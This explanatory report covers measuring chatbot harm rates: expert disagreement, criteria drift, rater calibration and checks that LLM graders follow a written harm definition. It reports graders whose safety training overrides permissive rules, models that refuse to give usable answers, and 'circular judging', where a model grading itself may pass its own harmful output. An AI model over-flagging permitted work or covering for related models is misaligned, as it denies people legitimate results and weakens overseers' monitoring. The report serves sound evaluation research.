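A language model also sorted 129 disagreements from recordings of the conversations by main cause. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 11% the text was confusing or its relation to the original question was unclear. In 9% somebody did not know of relevant earlier work. In 23% the researchers disagreed about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, in 21% they weighted importance, feasibility and novelty differently, and the rest had other causes. On this evidence, careful rereading and clearer writing would have resolved little more than a quarter of the disagreements. The proportions for harm labels may be quite different, but any team can record its own discussions and count the causes.

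Filtering raised agreement much further but removed most of the data. Baig and colleagues had 328 comparisons before discussion, and only 58 remained when they kept those made with strong confidence after it. When they also required the proposals' scores to differ by at least two points, agreement reached 83%, but on only 18 comparisons. They recovered some data by pairing proposals written for different questions, and the finished benchmark has 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%. The filtering also left the researchers unevenly represented. One supplied 38 of the 92 reference answers, two others supplied 41 between them, and four of the ten supplied none. Confidence is partly a matter of temperament, so a harm definition tested this way could drift towards the opinions of the most confident experts.

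The trade was reasonable for TASTE, because a test of whether models can recognise the better proposal needs pairs in which one really is better. But a harm rate has to cover everything the chatbot produces, including the replies experts disagree on. In the earlier example, where two experts split on 40 of 1,000 replies, dropping those 40 raises agreement from 96% to 100% and kappa from 0.65 to 1, although neither expert has changed a label. Two graders that match the experts on the remaining 960 will both get perfect scores, even if one calls all 40 disputed replies harmless and the other calls them all harmful. On the full batch, the first grader reports 40 harmful replies and the second reports 80.

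The missing items are also unlikely to be random. Suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement among Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists, so keeping only the items they agreed on would have disproportionately removed the most dangerous subjects. In the VERA-MH study, requiring unanimity would have removed 114 of the 450 ratings. An organisation can instead keep such items in its gold set with each expert's original label, and report a grader's results separately for unanimous and divided items. The two graders above would then score the same on the 960 unanimous replies and differ completely on the 40 divided ones, where the organisation still has to decide what its definition means.

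## How experts' standards shift while they label

A team can agree on what its definition means and still find six months later that its experts apply it differently, even though the wording hasn't changed. Research suggests this happens because people work out what they want while they look at outputs, and because they judge each item against the others they have seen.

### Criteria that form during grading

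Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues introduced the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The tool suggests criteria, the user marks some outputs good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks. Nine practitioners who had built products on language models tried it for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. The outputs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had to extract up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence.

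The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to start grading to find out what their criteria were. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

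Reinterpreting a criterion is more worrying for a harm count than adding one, because a new criterion has to be written down, where colleagues can see it, while a reinterpretation leaves the text unchanged. In the proper-noun case, the standard also moved towards what the model was already doing. The invented chatbot's experts might read dozens of replies that mildly romanticise self-harm, come to regard them as normal for a chatbot, and label only worse ones "harmful". The measured rate would then fall even though the chatbot had not improved.

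One participant tried to keep their standards from shifting, and twice mentioned giving a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues say this may be good labelling practice but was bad for their purpose, which was to capture what the user really wanted. A team that measures a trend puts consistency first.

They doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs and new outputs keep arriving. Their sessions were too short to test this. The participants were also developers writing their own criteria for a low-stakes task, whereas a harm team's clinicians apply a guideline that colleagues have already debated. The study is therefore good evidence of how people form definitions, but weaker evidence that a finished definition will drift.

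Experts may also start with firmer criteria than developers do. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used such services. Each wrote criteria for three tasks, first from the prompt alone and then after reading answers from three models. Five language models did the same.

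The experts wrote down much of their professional knowledge before they saw any answers. One dietitian required that recommended cereals have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. The criteria they added later were more often about presentation. Dietitians wrote an average of 0 criteria about ease of understanding before reading the answers and 4.2 afterwards. The average number of criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6.

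Szymanski and colleagues ask whether such changes are genuine criteria drift or resemble overfitting, in which a machine-learning model matches its training examples too closely and does badly on others. Their examples suggest some of each. When one answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling for weight loss, a dietitian added a rule against both. That looks like learning, because the dietitian would presumably object to those diets in any answer. The same dietitian also asked for a bulleted list of foods under each recommendation, perhaps more because the answers they had just read used lists and headings than because of their knowledge of dietetics.

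The groups' criteria also became more alike once everyone had read the same answers. People who revise their beliefs on the same evidence tend to change them in similar ways, so a harm team's experts could agree more at the end of a pilot only because they had all read the same 50 replies. Testing their agreement on different replies guards against this.

It is hard to tell how much of the change came from seeing the answers, because the researchers asked participants to refine or add criteria in the second phase and had no group do this without seeing answers. Extra time alone may explain some additions. The researchers also did not test whether the earlier or later criteria give more reliable scores.

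An automated grader can influence people's judgements too. Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *EvalAssist*, watched 15 practitioners refine criteria for a language-model grader across 131 evaluations. To resolve disagreements with the grader, participants sometimes rewrote a criterion and sometimes changed their own judgement. Changing a judgement may just correct a slip, but experts should still label a gold set before they see the grader's results. Otherwise, the team will end up checking the grader against labels that the grader influenced.

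### When the harm becomes rarer

Standards can also shift because the mix of items changes. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout the experiment. For the other, that share stayed at 50% for 200 dots and then fell in steps to 6%. As blue dots became rare, students in the second group began to call dots from the ambiguous middle of the range blue, though they had earlier called such dots not blue.

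The effect persisted when the researchers told students that blue dots would become less common, and when they asked students to answer consistently. It also persisted when they offered $10 to the five most consistent students, although students offered the money shifted less than those who weren't asked to be consistent. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, students' idea of blue narrowed.

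Levari and colleagues found the same widening when students judged whether 800 computer-generated faces were threatening, and when participants judged 240 research proposals as if they sat on an ethics board. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. The proposal task is the closest to harm labelling because it involves reading and moral judgement. *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* reports a similar but small widening in what people count as mental illness.

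People can also become less likely to identify something as it gets rarer. When they search simulated airport X-rays for weapons, they miss a much larger share if 2% of bags contain one than if 50% do. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced the difference between this result and the opposite one to feedback. They had 51 people judge whether dots were blue, 600 with feedback after every answer and another 600 without it. In both rounds, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. As blue dots became rarer, people became more likely to call the same shade blue without feedback, and less likely to with it.

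Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious. The caution can persist after the feedback stops. When the experiment was repeated with shapes, people who had done the feedback round first did not widen the category in the later round without feedback.

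None of the participants in these experiments was a harm expert applying a written guideline, so applying the results to a harm team is an inference. Suppose the experts label the invented chatbot's replies to 1,000 difficult test prompts. Before a fix, 200 replies are clearly harmful and 100 are borderline, and the experts fail 20 of the borderline ones. The fix removes 150 of the clearly harmful replies but doesn't change the number of borderline replies.

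| | Before the fix | After, same standard | After, wider standard | After, narrower standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful replies | 200 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Borderline replies that experts fail, out of 100 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 5 |
| Total failures | 220 | 70 | 110 | 55 |
| Measured fall | | 68% | 50% | 75% |

Measured improvement will be too small if the experts' standard widens and too large if it narrows. Widening seems more likely when experts seldom learn whether a label was right, because they resemble the participants who got no feedback. But a team that regularly corrects its experts' labels could lead them to narrow their standard. Standards should shift less under a detailed guideline than under a bare instruction to say whether a dot is blue, although these experiments can't show how much less.

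The shift should depend on how common the harm is in the batches that experts read, which the team controls. As new harmful replies become rarer, the team can add old ones to keep the mix roughly constant, and leave the old ones out of the count. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe some supporting evidence from a 2022 study by Levari. The widening shrank or disappeared when the range of the rare category expanded as the category became rarer, so that ambiguous items kept their relative position. They also warn that the effect may depend on what people are judging, since it seems to occur for women's body size but not men's.

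### Pilot, stopping rule, freeze and calibration

School testing has a similar problem, because examiners have to score written answers to the same question consistently from year to year. In the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests American pupils, scoring guides may change after a pilot test but rarely change after their first full use, according to NCES, the federal statistics agency responsible for NAEP. A team labeling harm can likewise revise its guide after a pilot and then rarely change it once full labeling has begun.

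The experts may change anything during the pilot. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they see any output, so that the criteria reflect professional standards and not what one model tends to produce. The invented chatbot's clinicians would therefore draft their criteria using only typical user messages. They would then read replies, preferably from several chatbots, and take their time marking errors and omissions instead of giving quick scores. Whenever a reply prompts a new rule, they can ask whether they would want the same rule for another chatbot's reply. The rule against carb cycling would pass this test, but the one about the bulleted list might not.

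The pilot needs a stopping rule because the experts may never feel finished. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study thought everyone should have to look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. That is a sensible start, but too few to justify freezing the text. Even if experts label 100 fresh, randomly chosen replies without needing to change the text, up to about 3% of such replies could still require a change, at 95% confidence. After 300 replies, the limit is 1%. The team might therefore stop once its experts have labelled 300 fresh replies from the difficult batch without changing the text, and their agreement is above a target set in advance. A final date is also useful in case they never meet these conditions.

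When the team freezes the definition, it gives the text a version number and stores it with its examples and training material. The experts then relabel the pilot items, because their early labels follow earlier drafts and may not match the final version.

The labelling procedure has to be kept fixed along with the text of the definition. NCES reports that agreement between scorers on the 2007 writing test differed significantly from 2002, mainly because procedures had changed. In 2002 scorers often discussed difficult answers in pairs or groups, while in 2007 each worked alone. A team labelling harm that made the same change could mistake its effect for a change in the experts' standards.

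Experts hold a calibration session before each later round of labelling. They label items that already have agreed labels, compare their answers with those labels, and go back to the text wherever they differ. NAEP scorers qualify by scoring answers from previous years, and NCES's *NAEP Scoring* adds that supervisors then review about 5% of each scorer's work. *The Quest for Consistency*, by the test-scoring company Measurement Incorporated, describes checking scorers against papers that experts have already scored and rescoring the work of those who do badly.

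Calibration gives experts feedback, so a session with very few harmful items could leave them too reluctant to call anything harmful. If Lyu and colleagues' result also holds for experts, the calibration set should contain plenty of harmful items, including borderline ones.

### Re-labelling old items

Experts may label more carefully in a calibration session than on an ordinary day. To find out how they usually label, the team can mix old replies that the experts are unlikely to remember with new ones, and hide the dates and earlier labels. The team can then compare the experts' new labels for the old replies with their earlier ones.

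In trend scoring, educational testers compare the marks that current and earlier scorers give the same answers. NAEP's scoring system shows current scorers a pool of answers that earlier scorers marked. For one reading test, NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* covers answers from 2012 that scorers marked again in 2020.

NCES also sets tolerances. For items with two or three score points, agreement between old and new scores should be within 8 percent of the agreement between scorers in the earlier year, and kappa should exceed 0.7. For items with four to six points, the figures are 10 percent and 0.6.

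An agreement target alone isn't enough for a harm rate, because it doesn't show the direction of disagreement. A drop in agreement from 90% to 84% would be within tolerance. But if all the extra disagreements were replies that experts used to pass and now fail, the harmful share of that batch would rise by six percentage points. The team therefore has to check whether the new labels are stricter or more lenient.

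Comparing the average old score with the average new one can give a false answer about whether scorers' standards have changed, because the result depends on which old papers are sampled. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, give an extreme example with papers scored 1 or 2. Whichever papers are sampled, today's scorers give half of the old 1s a 2 and half of the old 2s a 1. If the sample has 50 papers of each kind, the average stays the same and the scorers appear not to have changed. With ten 1s and ninety 2s, the average falls by 0.4 and they look stricter. With eighty 1s and twenty 2s, it rises by 0.3 and they look more lenient.

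Their remedy is to analyse papers separately by original score. They compare today's scores for papers that first received a 1 with the scores a second scorer gave those papers at the time, and do the same for papers that first received a 2. This requires double scoring the first time, so a harm team has to plan for it before the freeze.

Suppose a chatbot's team sets aside 200 borderline replies in January, 100 that an expert labelled harmful and 100 that the expert labelled harmless. A second expert labels them that month and disagrees about 15 in each group. In July the team slips all 200 into a larger batch, and the experts reverse 14 of the harmful labels and 35 of the harmless ones. The 14 reversals are close to January's level of disagreement, but the 35 are 20 above it, too large a gap to put down to chance, so the experts have become stricter. If the team had re-labelled only the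 replies first labelled harmful, it would have missed this change.

The experts can then reread the replies whose labels changed, with the text beside them. If the text clearly supports the January labels, they recalibrate and relabel July's new borderline replies. If it supports both readings, the team has found an ambiguity that the pilot missed. The comparison shows only that the standard moved, and January's labels may have been worse.

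Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes research published in 2019 on scorer drift in a large testing programme. Essay scorers became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others, but the combined effect was less than one point on tests with score ranges of 432–582 points. The company has a commercial interest in stable scoring, but the result is plausible because shifts in opposite directions partly cancel in a total.

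*The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* used samples of about 1,200 and 2,000 pupils from two consecutive years of a statewide test. Scorers marked the first year's papers again so that the researchers could adjust for differences in scoring severity between the years. For writing, the adjustment changed the test's estimated difficulty and pupils' proficiency classifications. The study found no consistent direction of drift across grades or subjects, so a team could not correct for it by assuming that scorers always become stricter.

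A harm rate is more like a proficiency classification than an average score, because the defect definition sets a cut-off. A small change in how strictly experts judge can move many replies across the cut-off if they lie close to it, and strictness about one kind of harm does not necessarily cancel out leniency about another. The reassuring result from the essay totals may therefore not apply to harm rates.

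### What experts learn after the freeze

One objection to freezing criteria is that it discards what experts learn. Suppose that in May the invented chatbot starts telling users that their scars show how strong they are. These replies count as harmless under the frozen criteria, which don't mention them. By June every clinician on the team thinks the replies encourage self-harm. Requiring the clinicians to label them harmless anyway would keep the labels consistent but make the count misleading. Shankar and colleagues' comparison with courts, whose standards are never fully settled because new cases keep coming, strengthens the objection.

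The usual answer is that such learning belongs in a dated revision of the text, where everyone can see when the standard changed and what difference it made. If each clinician instead starts failing these replies as soon as she is convinced, the failure rate will rise gradually over several weeks, and nobody will know how much of the rise came from the chatbot. The comparison with courts also supports this answer, because judges change a standard in dated written decisions.

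This answer works only if experts can record their objections in the meantime. The team can add a second field to the labelling form for chatbot replies that the expert considers harmful but the frozen text does not cover. The main label then follows the frozen text, and the second field shows how much the text is missing. Experts may also stretch the definition less if they can record an objection separately. The organisation can fix the chatbot without waiting for the definition to be revised.

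The separation will not be perfect. Levari and colleagues' students shifted even when trying to be consistent, and clinicians who are now convinced that a reply is dangerous may find it hard to label as they did in January. Blind re-labelling measures how far their standards have shifted. It takes expert time in every round (200 extra labels in the example above), but a team that skips it must rely on its experts' word that they are still applying the same standard.

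## Checking that the automated grader follows the written definition

Experts read only a few hundred replies in each round. The grader labels the rest, and hardly anyone reads its verdicts. It may be applying the experts' definition, or a different one that gives the same answers in easy cases. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), safety evaluations inform the decision to deploy a model, and "safer than its predecessor" means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations somebody built. If the grader behind those scores departs from the experts' definition, the claim is no longer about the harm the experts defined.

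### Training the definition in, or putting it in the prompt

The older way to give a grader its definition is to train a classifier on examples. People label thousands of items as safe or unsafe under a policy, and training adjusts the classifier's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it reproduces their labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier never receives the policy itself. It infers a boundary between safe and unsafe items from what the unsafe examples have in common.

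The newer method is to put the definition in a language model's prompt, next to the item being graded. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download, to work this way. A user supplies a policy and a piece of content, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning.

The two methods differ most when the definition changes. Suppose the invented chatbot's experts add praise for extreme fasting to their definition of harm. If the grader is a trained classifier, they have to find the training examples whose labels the new rule changes, collect enough new examples for the classifier to learn the pattern, and retrain it. If the definition is in the prompt, somebody adds a sentence to it. With either method, the experts have to relabel the gold set, because a grader that follows the new definition will score worse against the old labels. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard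 on a dataset it had released in 2022, it adapted one of its current policies to allow for changes since then.

A trained classifier is faster and uses less computation than a prompted grader, which has to process the whole definition for every item and then reason about it. In some of its recent launches, OpenAI spent as much as 16% of total computation on safety reasoning. To reduce this in areas such as self-harm, it first runs a small classifier to pick out relevant content, then applies Safety Reasoner, its internal prompted grader, only to that content. This makes sense for blocking content, but it complicates measurement. Replies that the small classifier misses are never checked against the written definition, so a team that counts harms this way also needs experts to label a sample of the replies the classifier discarded.

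OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform its prompted grader, gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gave graders several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the grader matched the gold label under every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got 46.3% of items right, compared with 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. These scores understate how accurate the graders are on a single policy. A grader that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, independently, would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so readers can't calculate single-policy accuracy from these scores.

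The same test shows that models have to learn to follow a supplied definition. The larger gpt-oss model scored 32.5% before OpenAI trained it further to make the larger gpt-oss-safeguard, which scored 46.3%.

A team can also combine the two methods by training a model on examples that include the written definition. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, did this with codebooks, which are political scientists' equivalent of annotation guidelines. Each training example contained the whole codebook, a document and the correct label. They measured F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall (the share of items belonging in a category that the grader finds) with precision (the share of items the grader puts in a category that belong there). On news of political violence in Pakistan, training raised the F1 of the small model Mistral-7B from 0.53 to 0.82. Training used almost 21,000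 labelled reports and took about seven hours on one consumer graphics card, although progress levelled off after about a tenth of the examples. On American protest news, the gain was only 0.07.

A high score after such training doesn't show that the model uses the codebook. Every example for a given task included the same codebook, so the model could have learned the labels from the examples alone, as an ordinary classifier does. The team would find out only when it edited the definition and the model's labels didn't change.

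### When the grader uses its own idea of the harm

Language models learn what people generally mean by "protest" or "self-harm" before anyone gives them a definition. Halterman and Keith point out that the Crowd Counting Consortium counts rallies in support of a person or issue as protests, while the CAMEO scheme for coding political events excludes them. A grader that relied on the general meaning of "protest" would give the same count under both definitions. It would look accurate under whichever definition was closer to that meaning, and researchers might mistakenly conclude that it was following that definition.

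The four models tested were openly available and small even for 2024, at 7 to 12 billion parameters, so their scores are out of date. Their mistakes still show what to look for. One model labelled a manifesto sentence about education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook's entry for welfare excludes education. It also labelled a news report "rally", apparently because the word appeared in the first sentence, but the event met the codebook's definition of a demonstration. In an experiment on the Pakistan codebook, the full text gave the best results, but a version with only the category names did better than one with both names and definitions.

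A model's own view of what is harmful may be harder to override with a written definition than its views on other subjects, because developers train models to treat harmful material with caution. RAND, an American research organisation, lists bias, low robustness and disagreement with expert judgement as weaknesses of existing language-model graders, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields.

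Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, tested what happens when the rules permit something a model has learned to treat as harmful. They took 2,000 online posts and wrote four sets of rules for different settings. Each set forbids certain kinds of post and permits everything else. For example, the rules for product reviews on a shopping site forbid insults in general, while those for live chat at video-game competitions forbid insults about gender but permit most others. More than 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, applied each set without being trained on it.

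The models did worst on the video-game chat. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the chat rules, so about half the chat posts it flagged were permitted. Dong and colleagues suggest that models react to offensive words and that their safety training overrides the rules.

That may well be right, but precision is weak evidence for it because precision also depends on how many posts break the rules. Judging by the paper's counts of each type of offence, at most about 500 of the 2,000 posts broke the chat rules, while at least 591 and perhaps more than 1,000 broke the shopping rules. A grader might catch 90% of violations and wrongly flag 30% of permitted posts under both sets of rules. If 1,000 of the 2,000 posts were violations, it would flag 900 posts correctly and 300 wrongly, a precision of 0.75. If 500 were violations, it would flag 450 correctly and 450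 wrongly, a precision of 0.50. Its precision would fall slightly more than GPT-4.1's did, even though it follows both sets of rules equally well.

The reference labels are another weakness. A committee of three language models supplied most of them, and people decided only the items on which all three disagreed. These three models were also among those being tested. If all three tended to reject insults that should be permitted, the reference labels would contain the same mistake and the benchmark would understate the problem.

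Two easy remedies had little effect. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised average F1 across six models from 0.58 to 0.61. Letting models reason at length before answering raised DeepSeek-v3.1's score from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 0.57 to 0.55. Dong and colleagues recommend turning reasoning off for moderation, mainly because of results on their other task, in which models list every violation in a post under fixed categories. DeepSeek did clearly worse on that task when it reasoned, and took seven times as long. Two models whose scores moved in opposite directions are not enough evidence to decide whether a grader that has to follow changing rules should reason before answering.

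The smaller gpt-oss model gave no usable answer for about 94% of posts under three of the rule sets and for 33% under the fourth. The larger one failed on between 13% and 46%, and Dong and colleagues left both out of the main comparison. The posts were the same each time, so the refusals depended on the instructions as well as the content. If a pipeline recorded an empty answer as "harmless", the replies most likely to trigger a refusal would count as passes. A team should count refusals separately and send those items to people. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by training these two models further, so anyone adopting it should check for refusals first.

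### Tests that separate the text from the grader's own view

An ordinary gold set can't show whether a grader follows the written definition, because the definition and the common idea of the harm agree on most items. To test this, the experts might include 40 items on which the two differ in a gold set of 200. For example, the invented chatbot's poem about self-harm is harmless under the definition, but a cautious grader may object to it. A reply that describes self-harm as a reasonable way to get through a bad week is harmful, even if its tone is warm and polite.

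In the simplest test, the team grades the gold set twice, once with the full definition and once with only the phrase "encourages self-harm". Suppose the results are as follows.

| Replies on which the grader matches the experts | With the full text | With the name only |
|---|---|---|
| 160 ordinary replies | 152 | 152 |
| 40 replies where the text and the common idea differ | 26 | 18 |
| All 200 | 178 (89%) | 170 (85%) |

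The middle row shows that the definition helps, but that the grader still gets 14 of the 40 telling cases wrong. This is hard to see in the overall figures, where the grader looks good and seems hardly to need the definition. If removing the definition had changed nothing, the grader might have been ignoring it, or its own idea of harm might already have matched the experts'. Changing the definition, rather than removing it, would show which explanation was right.

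A category's name can mislead a grader even when the grader has the definition. Halterman and Keith replaced informative category names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1". Then they shuffled the real names, so that the definition of a riot might appear under the name of another category. Both models they tested did worse with neutral names and with shuffled ones. For the chatbot, the team could replace "encourages self-harm" with "category 1" throughout the guideline. A grader that fails with neutral names is relying on the original name, and it might not apply a narrower definition if the experts later wrote one under that name. Failure with shuffled names is less worrying, since even a careful person might take the mismatch for a misprint.

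The most informative test is to reverse one rule and grade the same items again. Suppose 30 out of 100 replies are requested fiction that shows self-harm bringing relief but doesn't recommend it to the reader, and the other 70 have nothing to do with fiction. The 30 replies are harmless under the original rule and harmful under the reversed one.

| Grader | Fiction labelled harmful, original rule | Fiction labelled harmful, reversed rule | Other replies whose label changes |
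|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the text | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 70 |
| Always treats such fiction as harmful | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 70 |
| Becomes stricter about everything | 2 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 15 of 70 |

If the team tested only the reversed rule, the grader that always objects to such fiction would appear perfect. The last grader applies both versions of the fiction rule fairly well, but the edit also changed how it judges replies the rule doesn't cover. A team that looked only at fiction would miss this. The test also avoids the difficulty with precision in GMP, because the items stay the same and the team compares individual labels.

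A grader that fails to follow a rule may be overriding it or may have missed it. A test by Halterman and Keith helps distinguish the two. They added a note to a category saying that it does not apply to any document that discusses an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to the documents. They tested each document with and without the sentence, and with and without the note. The label should change only when both were present. A grader that did not apply the note would still be right in three of the four cases, so Halterman and Keith required all four to be correct, and both models did poorly.

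A rule about elephants doesn't conflict with a model's safety training, so a grader that fails this test is probably overlooking exceptions in the guideline, and a shorter or clearer prompt may help. If it passes but doesn't follow the fiction rule, its learned judgements are probably overriding the text, and the team may need a different model or further training.

Pairs that differ by one edit that crosses the boundary, such as the chatbot's poem with and without the added last stanza, test a grader on finer distinctions. The team should give credit only when the grader labels both items correctly. A grader that labeled everything harmful would get half the items right but none of the pairs, and one that labeled at random would get a quarter of the pairs. Some pairs should differ by an edit that doesn't cross the boundary, such as a new title for the poem, to check that the grader doesn't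 change its label after just any edit.

Of these tests, boundary pairs need the most expert time, because experts have to write or check the second member of each pair. To reverse a rule, they only have to mark which items it covers. Other tests need no expert labels. Halterman and Keith gave models definitions copied word for word from the codebook, as well as the codebook's own examples, and asked which category each belonged to. Three of the four models did well, and Halterman and Keith dropped the fourth from later stages. They also changed the order of the categories, which shouldn't affect any label but changed some of every model's labels. A harm team can run these checks in an afternoon and use its experts' time only on graders that pass.

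Reading the grader's explanations also takes little effort and can reveal rules it has misquoted. But a sensible explanation doesn't prove that the grader followed the written definition. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to interpret.

Teams should repeat the tests whenever they edit the prompt, even if only for style. Rewording a rubric can change a grader's judgements on items outside a benchmark even when its agreement with the benchmark stays the same.

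### Measuring a grader's errors against expert labels

A grader that follows the text will still make mistakes, and the team has to know which kind. Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, compared graders on a gold set of adult content labelled by its trained specialists. The graders included language models, some with a "balanced" prompt and others with a prompt meant to keep false positives low. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) reports each result as a difference, in percentage points, from the score of a single non-expert reviewer.

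| Grader | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +3.6 | +4.0 | −2.8 | +6.8 |
| GPT-5, balanced | +0.9 | +13.5 | +16.5 | −3.0 |
| GPT-5, low false positives | −5.8 | −10.3 | −0.5 | −9.8 |
| GPT-4.1, balanced | −3.2 | +9.0 | +20.0 | −11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced | −6.9 | +22.5 | +47.7 | −25.3 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a grader labels harmful, so an increase is bad. Informedness combines it with recall:

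informedness = recall − false positive rate

A perfect grader has an informedness of 1. A grader that flags everything has 100% recall and a 100% false positive rate, so its informedness, the difference between the two, is 0. A grader that flags nothing or flags at random also scores 0. Flagging more of everything therefore doesn't raise the score, even though it catches more harm.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught far more adult content than the single reviewer did, but its false positive rate exceeded the reviewer's by twice as much as its recall did. The majority of three had a false positive rate 2.8 points below the single reviewer's, so the reviewer's rate must have been at least 2.8%, and Gemini must have wrongly flagged at least 50.5% of the harmless items. Recall can't exceed 100%, so the reviewer must also have missed at least 22.5% of the adult content. GPT-5 with the balanced prompt came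 within three points of this reviewer on informedness, but a reviewer who missed that much adult content is a low standard.

Tian and colleagues conclude that language models performed as well as one non-expert but not as well as the specialists. Measured by informedness, that conclusion is fair for GPT-5 with the balanced prompt but overstates how well the others did.

Accuracy, the share of all items labelled correctly, hides most of this. Gemini with the balanced prompt (−6.9) and GPT-5 with the low-false-positive prompt (−5.8) look similar on accuracy, but Gemini flagged far too much, while GPT-5 missed more than the reviewer did. A team that switched from Gemini to GPT-5 could see its measured harm rate fall sharply with little change in accuracy.

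Accuracy also depends on the mix of items:

accuracy = harmful share × recall + harmless share × (1 − false positive rate)

The published differences are consistent with a gold set in which about 58% of items are adult content. In that set, Gemini's higher recall raises its accuracy by about 13 points relative to the reviewer's, and its additional false positives lower it by about 20, for a net loss of 7. If only 5% of items were adult content, Gemini with the same error rates would be about 44 points less accurate than the reviewer. GPT-5 with the balanced prompt, the most accurate model on the gold set, would be 15 points less accurate than the reviewer, and GPT-5 with the low-false-positive prompt would match the reviewer. The choice of grader could therefore change with the mix of items, even if each grader's error rates stayed the same.

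A grader's error rates on ordinary traffic would probably differ from those on Pinterest's gold sets, which Pinterest deliberately stocks with rare content and edge cases. Ordinary images should cause fewer false alarms. The gold set can rank graders on difficult material, but a team needs a separate sample of ordinary traffic to learn how often a grader errs there. Informedness is also limited because it gives a point of recall the same weight as a point of false positive rate, although false positives can easily outnumber true positives when a harm is rare.

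In Pinterest's comparison, switching from the low-false-positive prompt to the balanced one raised GPT-5's false positive rate by 17 points but Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only about 4. Gemini may have been applying its own definition of adult content regardless of the prompt, or the prompts may have suited GPT-5 better. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, but testing the models with the definition removed or a rule reversed could.

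Pinterest's engineers also use the gold set to improve prompts, editing and retesting each one until it reaches a target, such as an informedness score 5% above a non-expert's. After enough rounds, a prompt may overfit those items. The usual protection is to withhold some expert-labelled items until the prompt is final. Halterman and Keith set aside 15% of each dataset and didn't use it during their experiments.

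Tian and colleagues suggest comparing labellers with each other as well as with the gold set. Labellers who agree with each other but not with the experts share a misreading of the policy. If they also disagree among themselves, as a low Cohen's kappa would show, the policy may be ambiguous. With language models, a shared misreading may come from similar training, so adding a second or third model won't necessarily expose it.

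Pinterest used to estimate how common adult content is from the majority vote of three reviewers. Switching to language models cut costs more than thirtyfold and produced results ten times faster, which gave it a strong reason to accept some loss of quality. No single model in the comparison matched the three reviewers on informedness, but Pinterest's production systems combine graders, so the comparison doesn't show how much quality it gave up.

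### Graders that mark their own work

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for applicants to its grant programme on AI and users' wellbeing, recommends checking graders against expert labels, reporting the agreement, and reading a sample of transcripts by hand. It also recommends splitting a complicated judgement into parts that each pass or fail. The chatbot's grader could check separately whether a reply urges self-harm, whether it presents self-harm as a good way to cope, and whether a piece of fiction recommends self-harm to the reader. If the grader's labels then differed from the experts' mainly on fiction, the team would know to examine the fiction rule.

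Anthropic's list of common faults includes criteria that leave borderline cases unclear and "circular judging", in which a model grades itself or a closely related model. If the invented chatbot and its grader came from the same model, whatever led the chatbot to give a reply might also lead the grader to pass it. Using another company's model reduces this risk but doesn't show that the new grader follows the written definition.

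*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking the model to assess the safety of the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The method takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. Since June 2026, it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

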